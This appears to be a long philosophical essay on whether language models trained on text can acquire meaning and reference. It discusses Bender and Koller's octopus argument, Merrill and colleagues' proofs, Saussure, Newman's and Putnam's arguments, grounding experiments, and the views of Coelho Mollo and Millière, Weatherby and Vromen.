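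Still, writers leave out a good deal that their readers can see. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, the person will expect chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed the original tests but made errors on changes of this kind. Other researchers found that spelling out what such changes imply removed many of the errors. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but few writers explain that people can see into transparent bags, so text is a poor source for facts like this.

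The leading systems also train on images and on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller said such additions could help. They suggested combining text with photographs, and mentioned dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. Human ratings are much like that record, since a rater indicates how well an answer met the intended goal.

Systems that can act receive a further kind of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes a file, then can't open it, and so gets feedback on its use of "file" and "delete". They add that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its parameters only if developers use the record for further training.

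The premise that the data contain only form is therefore false of these systems, though this doesn't show that they have learned meaning.

### How much one side of a relation can reveal

The intuition behind the third premise is that nobody could restore the missing English column of a French–English word list from the French words alone. But a model learns from sentences, and several mathematical results concern what it could recover from them.

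In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) started from the programmers' tests. They imagined a learner that can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets the right answer. The learner must then represent each expression so that another program can tell, without further queries, whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

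If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It tries possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one that equals the expression. "2 + 6" and "4 + 4" both lead to "8", so the learner represents them the same way.

Learning meaning from form can fail if values depend on context. Suppose a set of programs checks whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be any whole number or infinity. A learner asks whether the result is "true" when n is 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time the answer is yes. M could be infinite or 1,001, which would give different results when n is 2,000. However many questions the learner asks, some finite value of M will fit the answers as well as infinity does.

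Merrill and colleagues think their proof strengthens Bender and Koller's case, and they expect natural language to be harder still, though they make no strong claims about it. But the obstacle has little to do with form, because someone who ran the programs and watched what they printed would get the same answers and couldn't distinguish 1,001 from infinity either. Merrill and colleagues note that their proof would hold even if the answers revealed speakers' intents. The proof also allows no mistakes in any context, a standard that no human speaker meets. If n could never exceed 1,000, about ten well-chosen questions would be enough to determine it.

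*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) is more favourable to the idea that meaning can be learned from form. It proves that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of texts can be used to work out which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true.

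The simplest version concerns speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and a speaker who knows which can say only "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" or "John has at least two cats". With one cat, only "at least one" is true. With two, the speaker chooses between "at least one" and "at least two". If the speaker makes two independent choices, the probabilities are:

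| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least two | at least two | 1/12 |
| at least two | at least one | 1/12 |
| at least one | at least one | 5/12 |
| at least one | at least two | 1/12 |

After "at least two", the speaker is as likely to say "at least one" as to repeat the sentence, because "at least two" entails "at least one". After "at least one", the speaker is five times as likely to repeat it as to say "at least two", so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". A learner could discover this from the texts without knowing what a cat is.

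Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes speakers who follow Grice's principles by balancing information against effort. For them, x entails y exactly when:

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

The left side compares the probability of saying y after x with the probability of stopping after x, and the right side makes the same comparison with y in place of x. If the two sides are equal, adding y to x is as redundant as saying y twice.

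The proof requires perfect knowledge of these probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences would give good enough probabilities for four-word sentences with about ten billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would need ten million times as many. A model might estimate the probabilities of long sentences without having seen them, but they doubted that existing models could do this accurately enough.

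Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, using models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities helped to distinguish entailed sentences from others, and on general collections of sentence pairs, they helped more in models that predicted text better. But on those collections the result was the opposite of what the theory predicted, because entailed sentences were more likely than expected.

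People seem to be more repetitive than the theory assumes. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. By a cautious estimate, Gricean speakers would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. The researchers suggest that people repeat things partly to explain them.

These results show that one side of a relation can reveal how items on the other side are related. A learner could discover that one sentence is true whenever another is, without knowing which situations make either true. The learner would then know more than the torn word list suggests is possible, but would not have learned C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning. Whether enough of these relations could also determine what words refer to is a separate question.

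Bender and Koller also support their view with evidence about children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Television has pictures as well as words, so a lack of things to see can't explain why the children didn't learn from it. These findings suggest that children need to interact with people to learn language, but they don't show that every learner does.

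### Two senses of "form"

"Form" can mean a single signifier or the arrangement of many signifiers in a text. Bender and Koller's definition covers both, because both are observable.

If "form" means a single signifier, their third premise is close to Saussure's principle of arbitrariness. A learner cannot tell from the spelling of "sheep" that the word concerns an animal, and sound symbolism would hardly help. But the training data consist of sentences rather than separate signifiers. The people who wrote them already had signifieds, and what they meant affects how the words are arranged. Saussure also held that a sign's value comes from its relations to other signs.

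Bender and Koller acknowledge this. They describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form, and say that whatever O learns reflects those intents. Piantadosi and Hill similarly call text a projection of how people use concepts, but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that measurements of the moon's movements can support a theory of gravity, because gravity produced those movements. Mathematicians have also shown that a single series of measurements can sometimes reveal the shape of a system that varies in many dimensions.

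The comparison doesn't prove that text contains enough information. Physical systems follow laws that conversations may not, and Piantadosi and Hill mainly use the mathematics to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover. They also give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data didn't include the ions. It has learned an effect of zinc from the shapes of proteins, though not necessarily anything else about zinc. O might likewise learn the effects of coconuts on messages.

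Harnad's dictionary defends the third premise better than a single word does, because its signifiers are highly organised and the learner still seems stuck. But that intuition comes from imagining a person with limited time and memory, and it concerns finding out what the characters stand for in the world. It is less persuasive about whether the learner could work out each character's value relative to the others, which is all that the strong reading of Saussure requires.

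### The bear, the sum and the programs

Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear emergency on GPT-2. Their prompt described Robinson being chased by a bear with only sticks to defend himself, and GPT-2 continued a survivalist's advice to him. One continuation told him to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store", and another told him to place the sticks over his head. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no answer. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem.

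GPT-3 proved these predictions wrong in less than a year. OpenAI reported in 2020 that the model, which was trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition right when the prompt contained examples. Keller and Eisenmann report that models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Systems in 2026 can also give sensible advice about bears and work out what many short programs will print. GPT-3's addition is the clearer counterexample, because current systems have learned from more than text.

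These successes refute the claim that a system trained only on form could not do arithmetic, but not directly the claim that it lacks meaning. Bender and Koller foresaw a similar problem with translation, and wrote that if models trained separately on text in two languages came to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

That reply weakens the octopus example, because if success at a task can always show that the task didn't require meaning, failure at it can't show that meaning is missing. The octopus's failure with the bear would then illustrate the conclusion without supporting it. Bender and Koller could still treat that failure as evidence, but then good advice about bears would have to count as some evidence against their conclusion. Sahlgren and Carlsson ask critics to name something that nobody can do with language without "real"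 understanding, and giving advice about the bear was a candidate.

Searle avoids this difficulty because he assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. Havlík argues that neural networks refute him, since they can recognise faces and generate language, abilities that Searle linked to the biology of the brain. This counts against Searle's claim about faces, but better performance alone can't refute his argument about the room, which already assumes perfect answers.

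Some failures do suggest that models rely on which sentences are common. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Models trained to reason do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them. People also overlook typing errors in predictable sentences, so the difference between models and people here is one of degree.

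The test with the jumping dogs differs from the others because a model that has learned only from text has no way to connect its words with a photograph. Current systems can answer questions about photos because they have trained on images together with text, the kind of help Bender and Koller said a learner would need.

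## Whether relations among words can fix what they refer to

If a language model learned every difference that speakers draw among English words, it would have all the signifieds of English, on the strong reading of Saussure's theory of value. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) gives a simple reason to doubt that the model's word "sheep" would also refer to sheep: the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they refer to. This seems obvious for a handful of symbols but less so for a whole language, whose arrangement may be rich enough to give every word a unique place.

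### A chain of colours

Two colours are neighbours if one shades directly into the other. Among red, orange and yellow, orange has two neighbours, while red and yellow each have only orange. Someone who knew only this pattern could work out which of the three words means orange. They couldn't work out which of the other two means red and which means yellow, because swapping those words leaves every relation unchanged.

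A fourth word can remove the symmetry. Suppose the system also records that blood is typically red. "Blood" is then the only word for something that has a colour, "red" is the colour it has, "orange" is the neighbour of red, and "yellow" is the remaining word. The new relation has to differ in kind from the old one, because adding "pink" as another neighbour of red would produce a row of four words that is still symmetrical.

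Every word now has a description that fits no other word, as in Sofia's four-term system once its relations were uneven. But these descriptions don't identify what each word refers to in the world.

### Newman's objection

In 1927 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. On his view, we learn from physics how events are related, but not what the events or the relations are like in themselves. *The Concept of Structure* connects this view with the abstractness of the physics of his time. As Votsis explains in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, such knowledge amounts to the claim that the world has a certain structure under some relation R.

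The mathematician Max Newman thought we learn almost nothing about a collection of things from knowing only that it has a certain structure. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he pointed out that any collection can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things.

A spoon, a cloud, the city of Geneva and the number seven can have the same pattern of relations as the words "red", "orange", "yellow" and "blood". In mathematics any list of pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one that holds only between the spoon and the cloud and between the cloud and Geneva, and another that holds only between seven and the spoon. Suitable relations exist for all 24 ways of matching the four things to the four words. The pattern therefore reveals only how many things there are in the world.

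The obvious reply is that these are not real relations, since only the list connects a spoon with a cloud. If only natural relations count, such as similarity in appearance, very few sets of four things have the pattern. Newman expected this reply. He thought it would force Russell to separate important relations from trivial ones, which someone who claims to know only structure can't do, because knowing that a relation is important means knowing more than its structure. Russell conceded the point in a letter. Others have resisted it, and *Is Structure Not Enough?* argues that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative.

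Even natural relations among words may fit more than one set of things. The musical notes C, D and E form a row by similarity of pitch, just as red, orange and yellow do by similarity of colour, and a foghorn that always sounds a C would match blood, which is red. None of these relations is invented. How often a larger vocabulary would also fit a second set of things depends on how the world is organised, so experiments can help to find out.

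### Putnam's permutation argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar result by starting from true sentences instead of structure. His argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), works by rearranging what words refer to:

1. Start with the ordinary interpretation of English, in which "Geneva" refers to Geneva.
2. Choose any rearrangement of the things in the world, such as one that swaps Geneva with the Moon and leaves everything else alone.
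3. Let each name refer to whatever has taken the place of its old referent. "Geneva" now refers to the Moon, and "Calvin" still refers to Calvin.
4. Adjust every other expression to match. "Lived in" now holds between Calvin and the Moon, because on the old interpretation it held between Calvin and Geneva.

"Calvin lived in Geneva" is still true, and "Napoleon was born in Geneva" is still false. The same goes for sentences about everything or something, because the rearrangement neither adds nor removes anything. If π is the rearrangement, a is the old referent of a name, and P is the set of things to which an expression used to apply, then:

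a is in P exactly when π(a) is in π(P)

The left side means that a sentence is true on the old interpretation, and the right side means that it is true on the new one.

Putnam reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that it keeps its truth or falsity in every possible situation, which addresses a possible objection that meaning also covers what would be true if things were different. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. In all other situations both words refer to quarks, and no quark is on another quark, so the sentence is false, as it is under the usual interpretation.

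The argument can be applied to language models. Rearranging the referents of words doesn't change any text, so training on the text would produce the same model even if the words referred to cherries and the Moon.

But Putnam's argument applies to people's sentences too, and he did not conclude that people never refer to cats. He was arguing against the view that even an ideal theory of the world, one that fits every possible observation, might be false. Anyone who uses his argument only against language models has to explain how people's words refer despite it.

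Perhaps people escape this problem because they have seen Geneva, or have talked to others who have. Azzouni notes that before giving the argument, Putnam discusses "operational" constraints, which come from observation, and "theoretical" ones, which come from the sentences that speakers hold true. Critics proposed a further constraint, that a word refers to what caused people to use it. Putnam replied that the word "cause" can itself be reinterpreted. The American philosopher David Lewis objected in 1984 that, on the critics' proposal, causes themselves fix reference, whether or not anybody has a theory about them. Lewis also favoured natural properties over gerrymandered ones, the restriction that Russell needed.

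In *Putnam's Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen imagines a language with one special word, "water", and a theory that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many aren't. The theory is consistent and answers every question the language can express. But suppose the world contains finitely many water molecules and every sample of water is a finite collection of them. Then there are only finitely many samples, so the theory is false if "water" refers to water. Putnam can make it true only by letting "water" refer to something else, which means assuming that nothing has already fixed its reference.

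I take the two arguments to be sound against relations among words taken entirely by themselves.

 They leave open whether natural relations, or causes outside the text, could do the rest.

### Colours and directions recovered from text

Patterns in text might match the structure of the things it describes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) suggests, for example, that words for similar colours, such as "red" and "orange", may occur together more often than words for dissimilar ones, such as "red" and "green". If so, a model that learns from these patterns should arrange colour words roughly as people arrange colours by similarity.

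In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared vectors for English colour words, taken from models trained only on text, with positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look. They checked whether words with similar vectors named similar colours. They also fitted a simple mapping from the vectors to the colour space and tested it on held-out colours. Both methods showed a significant match, which was closer on average for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of that difference came from how people use the words, including how often they appear in fixed combinations.

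A year later, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick asked how many examples a model needs to connect its words with a world. They drew small grids in text, marked a position on each with a special character, and showed models which positions counted as, say, "left". The models then had to name positions they had not seen labelled, such as "right". GPT-3 could do this, but smaller models couldn't. GPT-3 also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole grid, which keeps the relations among directions but makes any memorised link between a word and a position wrong. In a similar test, GPT-3 was given numerical codes for a few colour words and worked out the codes for others.

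These models are far behind those of 2026, but the results still show how relations and examples can work together. In the chain of colours, a single example of red also settles which word means yellow, but an example of orange doesn't, because the words for red and yellow could still be swapped. A few well-chosen examples can therefore fix what many words refer to, provided the relations are already right. In both studies, though, researchers supplied the examples.

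### Whether different models find the same structure

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation of reality. Their theoretical argument uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. If each event left exactly one trace in text and one in pictures, the traces would have the same pattern of association in both. A learner that captured this pattern would arrive at the same similarities from either. Huh and colleagues accept that real text and pictures don't correspond so neatly, since no photograph conveys everything in a sentence about freedom of speech.

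Huh and colleagues tested the idea on about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many of these pictures and captions matched. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or simply poor agreement.

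Two papers from 2026 suggest that the agreement is more limited than it looked. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures give larger models higher scores just because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to find the score the same models would get by chance. Most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations then disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours survived. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that agreement about neighbours also fell substantially when they used millions of items instead of a thousand, and that what remained was mostly broad similarity of subject.

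A larger collection of pictures makes the comparison finer. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a finch may be any other birds. Among millions, they will be other finches, so the two models match only if both place the same finches closest together. A match that separates birds from lorries is real, but it can't settle whether a word refers to finches or to sparrows.

### Matching without examples

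Matching two sets of vectors without any known pairs is a harder test of structure. Piantadosi and Hill cite 2017 research that aligned word vectors from different languages this way, well enough to translate between them. So the correspondences someone had to supply to compare *mouton* with "sheep" can sometimes be found from the vectors alone.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar with vectors for whole texts. They trained a program to translate one model's vectors into another's, using different texts for each model so that it had no matching pairs to learn from. The translated vectors had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. For some pairs of models, the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without error. This is strong evidence that models trained on text share a structure, but the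 program only matched representations of text with other representations of text.

In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to match words with pictures. An invented example shows how this can work. A language model puts "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "dog" and "truck" 5 apart, and "cat" and "truck" 6 apart. A vision model has three unnamed groups of pictures, X, Y and Z. X and Y are 5 apart, Y and Z are 2 apart, and X and Z are 6 apart. Only one of the six ways to pair the words with the groups fits all three distances: X is "truck", Y is "dog" and Z is "cat".

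Swapping "cat" and "dog" would make two of the distances wrong by only 1 unit, so a little noise could make the wrong pairing fit better than the right one. Near-symmetries therefore cause almost as much trouble as the exact symmetry of the colour chain. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly, from six for three categories to more than 3.6 million for ten.

Schnaus and colleagues developed a faster way to search for the best pairing and tried it with many vision and language models on four collections of pictures. They often found matches far better than chance, especially for small sets of categories they had chosen because their distances made a good match likely. They also built a picture classifier that beat chance without using any labelled pictures. For these sets, natural similarities largely determined which words went with which pictures, which Newman said structure alone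 could not do. The method still assumes that the groups and the words cover the same categories, and it wouldn't work for a word whose referent nobody had photographed.

### What text leaves out

Text describes some features of things much better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with existing ratings from thousands of people. The ratings included how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is, how strongly people experience its referent through each sense, and how much they use different parts of the body to deal with it.

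The models matched people most closely on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on sensory features, and least on movement features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

Asking for ratings is an indirect way to study concepts, since a model may have learned how people talk about roses without producing human-like ratings of their smell. Still, the pattern makes sense, because writers often mention whether something is pleasant but seldom explain which muscles they use to pick it up. Relations that text leaves out can't help identify a referent.

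### Matching the world and being about it

Even if the relations among words perfectly matched the relations among some set of things, the match would not establish that the words refer to those things. Suppose a surveyor maps her village, and by coincidence the map fits another village exactly. Visitors could use it in either place, but it is a map of the village she surveyed. If she forgot a lane, the map is wrong about her village, even if it fits the other one perfectly.

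The same distinction affects experiments that match words with pictures. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) discusses the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's suggestion that matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects would be progress towards reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2023 study by Søgaard and others that compared 12 language models with 14 vision models and found that simple mappings between them could be quite precise. But a vision model's vector for a dog is also an internal state, so someone who doubts that the language model's vector refers to dogs can have the same doubt about the vision model's vector.

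Piantadosi and Hill are more optimistic, writing that having the right relationships among concepts lets a person determine what a word refers to. But the person relies on other concepts that already refer to something, as in their postage stamp example.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's vectors could refer to things without depending on people to interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Part of the difficulty, they argue, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections:

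| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A system's own images, sounds or movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, so that both have the same concept in mind |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, as in a database |

Only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world, such as dogs. The other kinds connect representations to each other, which doesn't explain how any of them is about anything. Relational grounding is the closest to Saussure's concept of value. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there could be any number of coherent networks of representations, so something else has to explain why ours fits our world. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely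 of the inferences they allow.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw their own answer from theories of how brain states represent things. To represent something, a state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, and must also have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. In a 2025 revision, they compare this with the heart, whose function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive. Some neurons in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges. When they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in certain optical illusions, they misrepresent the scene. Information alone can't explain such mistakes, because a state that responds to both edges and illusions carries information about both.

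Language models get information about what words refer to indirectly, through text. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, so they also rely on a chain of other people to connect them to it.

The function of a model's internal states is harder to establish, because the model's immediate task is only to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people judge the model's answers. If the judges prefer true answers, training favours internal states that help to produce them. Those states then have the function of tracking the relevant facts, and a false answer is a mistake about the world as well as a departure from likely text.

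A more cautious argument is that prediction alone may be enough to fix what words refer to in some areas. One example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held by the player whose turn it was, or held by the opponent. When researchers changed the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Ordinary text rarely follows such strict rules, so this argument applies to only a limited part of language.

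On this theory, pictures and robot bodies don't guarantee reference. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in that training that clearly selects for truth about the world. In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model broke instructions into steps, but it didn't learn from whether the robot's actions succeeded. In a 2026 post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider newer robot systems better candidates for reference, because the success or failure of these systems' actions partly shapes their internal states during training.

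The theory also separates reference from what a model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's. It would give the same answers, but on their view its states would refer to nothing, because training did not shape them. If they are right, researchers cannot establish reference by testing a model's answers or vectors alone, and would also need to know how the model was trained.

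### Objections to grounding by history

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model refers, when models are already impressive without it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly thinks that this stage mainly controls a model's output and doesn't change its internal representations much. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having reference are separate matters, since even quite simple animals have states that represent things. They can also say that training gives a state its function by preserving it as well as by creating it, so an existing state would acquire a function if further training preserved it because it helped produce true answers.

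A more serious difficulty is that judges reward answers they believe, which may be false. If they all thought that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training would favour states that lead to this answer, and those states would seem to have the function of tracking the judges' opinions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, similarly objects that the connection between a model's history and the world comes from human raters. He argues that theories of function became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that they lose that credibility when the standard is success with language.

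The objection is weaker for tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on opinion. A program, for example, either passes its tests or doesn't, and many systems of 2026 have trained on such tasks. But these tasks mostly concern code and mathematics, and can't easily give a model's word "sheep" the function of tracking sheep. For most ordinary words, the connection to things still depends on people. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this and says language models have only a derivative form of reference, mediated by language.

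Havlík asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière do distinguish reference from understanding, as they would for neurons that represent edges without understanding them. Their theory adds an account of error, which neither a match between vectors nor a system of differences can provide.

A model's concepts may not be the same as ours. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states of language models may represent things that human concepts don't pick out, because models develop under such different pressures. A state that researchers label "sheep" might track a feature that usually, but not always, coincides with sheep. To find out, researchers would have to look for cases where only one of the two is present, and ask which one training had rewarded the model for tracking.

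## Whether the signified belongs to the model, the language or the reader

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference in a model's internal states that acquired a function through training. Saussure's remark that the associations that make up a language are "realities that have their seat in the brain" could support a similar search for signifieds. But he also says that a language exists perfectly only in a community, and that "by himself the individual is incapable of fixing a single value", which could count against such a search.

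These remarks are compatible, since each speaker's brain could hold an approximate copy of the language while the speakers together determine what a good copy contains. But the remarks suggest three places the signified could be when a language model writes "sheep". It could be a state of the model, just as it is a state of a speaker's brain. It could belong to English, whatever happens inside the model. Or it could exist only in the people who read the text, since theirs are the only brains involved.

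### What "psychological" requires

Saussure calls the sign a "two-sided psychological entity". If "psychological" means belonging to a conscious mind, a model can have signs only if it is conscious, and the experiments on shared states don't show that it is.

Saussure mostly uses the word more narrowly. In his account of the conversation between A and B, he uses it to separate concepts and the impressions of words from sound waves and the activity of the vocal organs and the ear. All the speakers he knew of were people, so he had no reason to ask whether something could function as a concept without any experience.

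Some of Saussure's remarks suggest that having a sign doesn't require experience. He thinks speakers are largely unconscious of the laws of their language, and that the language has a potential existence in each brain, so a French speaker presumably still has the sign *arbre* while asleep. But he also describes the signifier as an impression on the senses, and his evidence is that people can recite a poem silently, which they know from experience. A critic could add that a sleeper's signs are psychological only because they can become conscious thoughts when the sleeper wakes.

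Saussure's comparison of language with chess doesn't settle the question. A bottle cap can serve as a knight, so a state of a computer could perhaps have the same value as a state of a brain. But the bottle cap is a knight only because the players treat it as one, and the computer state's value might also depend on how people treat it.

Saussure's theory of value relies on relations among signs, not on the experience of using them, so dropping the requirement of experience would change the theory little. A model's internal states could then be signifieds if they had the right relations to one another, though the states it uses for many languages in common seem too coarse for that.

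Even so, a model couldn't set the meaning of a French word by itself. The model that used *cravate* for something that ties trees together presumably had internal states that led it to do so, but it was wrong because French speakers don't use the word that way. At most, the model's states are a copy of French, and the copy's accuracy depends on how French speakers use the language.

Having a good copy of a language wouldn't make a model mean something by its words. Saussure held that an individual absorbs a language passively, whereas speaking is a deliberate act. Someone who has learned French but hasn't yet used it has the signifieds but hasn't meant anything by them. To show that a model means what it writes, researchers would also have to find something in it that resembles the deliberate act of speaking.

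### Language without thought or reference

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, looks for meaning in the language instead. In *Language Machines* (2025), he makes what he calls a wager, proposing to treat language as a web of signs with its own internal structure and to stop assuming that its primary function is to refer to things.

In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby accuses people on both sides of the AI debate of "remainder humanism", which means conceding that machines can do something, then insisting that people do it better or more truly. He thinks Bender does this when she makes the speaker's intent the essence of language, and Chomsky when he says that language is really cognition. Weatherby also includes people who expect machines to surpass us at everything, because they go on to ask what little will be left for humans.

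On his view, the relations among signs come first, and they make it possible to refer to a rock or to one's mother. He thinks language models suggest this picture, because developers compress an enormous amount of text into a model before anyone asks it about a particular thing. He concludes that we have captured language "along its most essential axis". He doesn't think we have captured intelligence, and he isn't sure intelligence is a coherent idea.

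*Computation and its Connotations*, Wolfendale's review of the book, explains how Weatherby draws on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Ordinary language is more predictable than a random string of words, in which no word gives any clue to the next. After "beware of the", a reader expects "dog" or perhaps "step". These expectations depend on grammar and on what people need to beware of, so Weatherby thinks they contain relations of meaning. He also borrows the linguist Roman Jakobson's idea of a poetic function, in which the connections among the words of a message matter more than what the message is about. Weatherby thinks this function comes first in language models, which would help explain why their writing can be coherent but factually wrong.

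His main evidence that models have captured language is that neither people nor software can reliably tell model-written text from human writing. This shows that models can produce the same kinds of text as people, but not that the text is independent of thought or reference, because the people who wrote the training text were thinking about things and referring to them. "Dog" often follows "beware of the" because some dogs bite. If dogs were harmless, English grammar would be the same, but "dog" would follow that phrase less often.

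The political scientist Henry Farrell draws a stronger conclusion from the book, in a passage that Mark Carrigan reproduces in *The most important book about LLMs that currently exists*. Farrell thinks language models show that language can exist as a system independently of the humans who use it, and can form new combinations. This is true in that a model can generate sentences while nobody is talking. Saussure could accept this, since he observed that people can learn dead languages from surviving texts. But those languages once had speakers, and he also held that a language never exists apart from the social fact. A model that learned English from English speakers doesn't show that English could have existed without speakers.

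Models also depend on people to keep their language up to date. Manley asked how a structuralist should deal with history, which Saussure set aside to study a language at one moment. Weatherby replied that models fit this approach well because they don't train while they talk to users. Each one contains a slice of a recent state of written language, with traces of earlier states. He attributes the lack of continuous training to safety concerns that go back to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to deny the Holocaust within hours of its release. For Saussure, however, a language changes through conversation. A model that doesn't learn from its conversations needs new text and further training to keep up.

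Weatherby's account doesn't require a speaking subject. If he is right, a model's sentences can have meaning as English sentences even if nobody means anything by them. He doesn't try to settle whether the model has thoughts of its own.

### Models of writing

Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) repeats Farrell's old joke that language models are perfect followers of Derrida, for whom there is nothing outside the text. In *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024), Vromen takes a similar idea seriously and wants a theory of meaning that needs neither referents nor minds, because a model in its first stage of training has no contact with things and nobody has shown that it is conscious.

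Vromen first applies Saussure's terms to language models, treating a token as the signifier and the vector that training gives it as the signified. But Saussure ranked writing below speech because he saw written words as only signs of spoken ones. Derrida objected that if signs are arbitrary and work through their differences, written signs are as much a part of language as spoken ones. A written sign also has to remain readable after its writer and intended reader have gone, so neither of them can permanently fix its meaning. Vromen thinks models learn this kind of language. On the traditional picture, thought represents the world, speech represents thought and writing represents speech. A language model starts instead from writing, which takes the place of the world, and whatever we might call the model's thought is a projection of that writing.

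Weatherby also values structuralism, but he told Manley that Derrida had misread Saussure and that Saussure's signifier is already "plenty 'material'". This reading is generous, because Saussure called the sound-image material only in the sense that it is sensory.

Vromen proposes that a meaning is a distribution over the contexts in which a sign occurs, with no final or fixed form. This fits the way models generate text, since they usually choose each token at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose unlikely tokens. If a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.8 and "mug" 0.2, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. "Cup" falls to about 0.67 and "mug" rises to about 0.33.

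The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Raising the temperature makes the next word less certain, but it doesn't make the meaning of "cup" vaguer. Similarly, a reader who doesn't know whether "my sister lives in" will continue with "Leeds", "Peru" or "a flat" still knows what "lives" means. Uncertainty about what someone will say is different from uncertainty about what their words mean, and the probability of the next token combines the two.

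Vromen also uses the theory to explain why models need far more text than a child hears. A model trained on less text would learn different relations among signs, and so a different language from ours. This may explain why the model needs that much text, but it doesn't explain how a child learns our language from far less.

Like Weatherby, Vromen avoids treating the model as a mind. The theory describes how signs behave in writing, and Vromen leaves its connection with knowledge and truth for later work.

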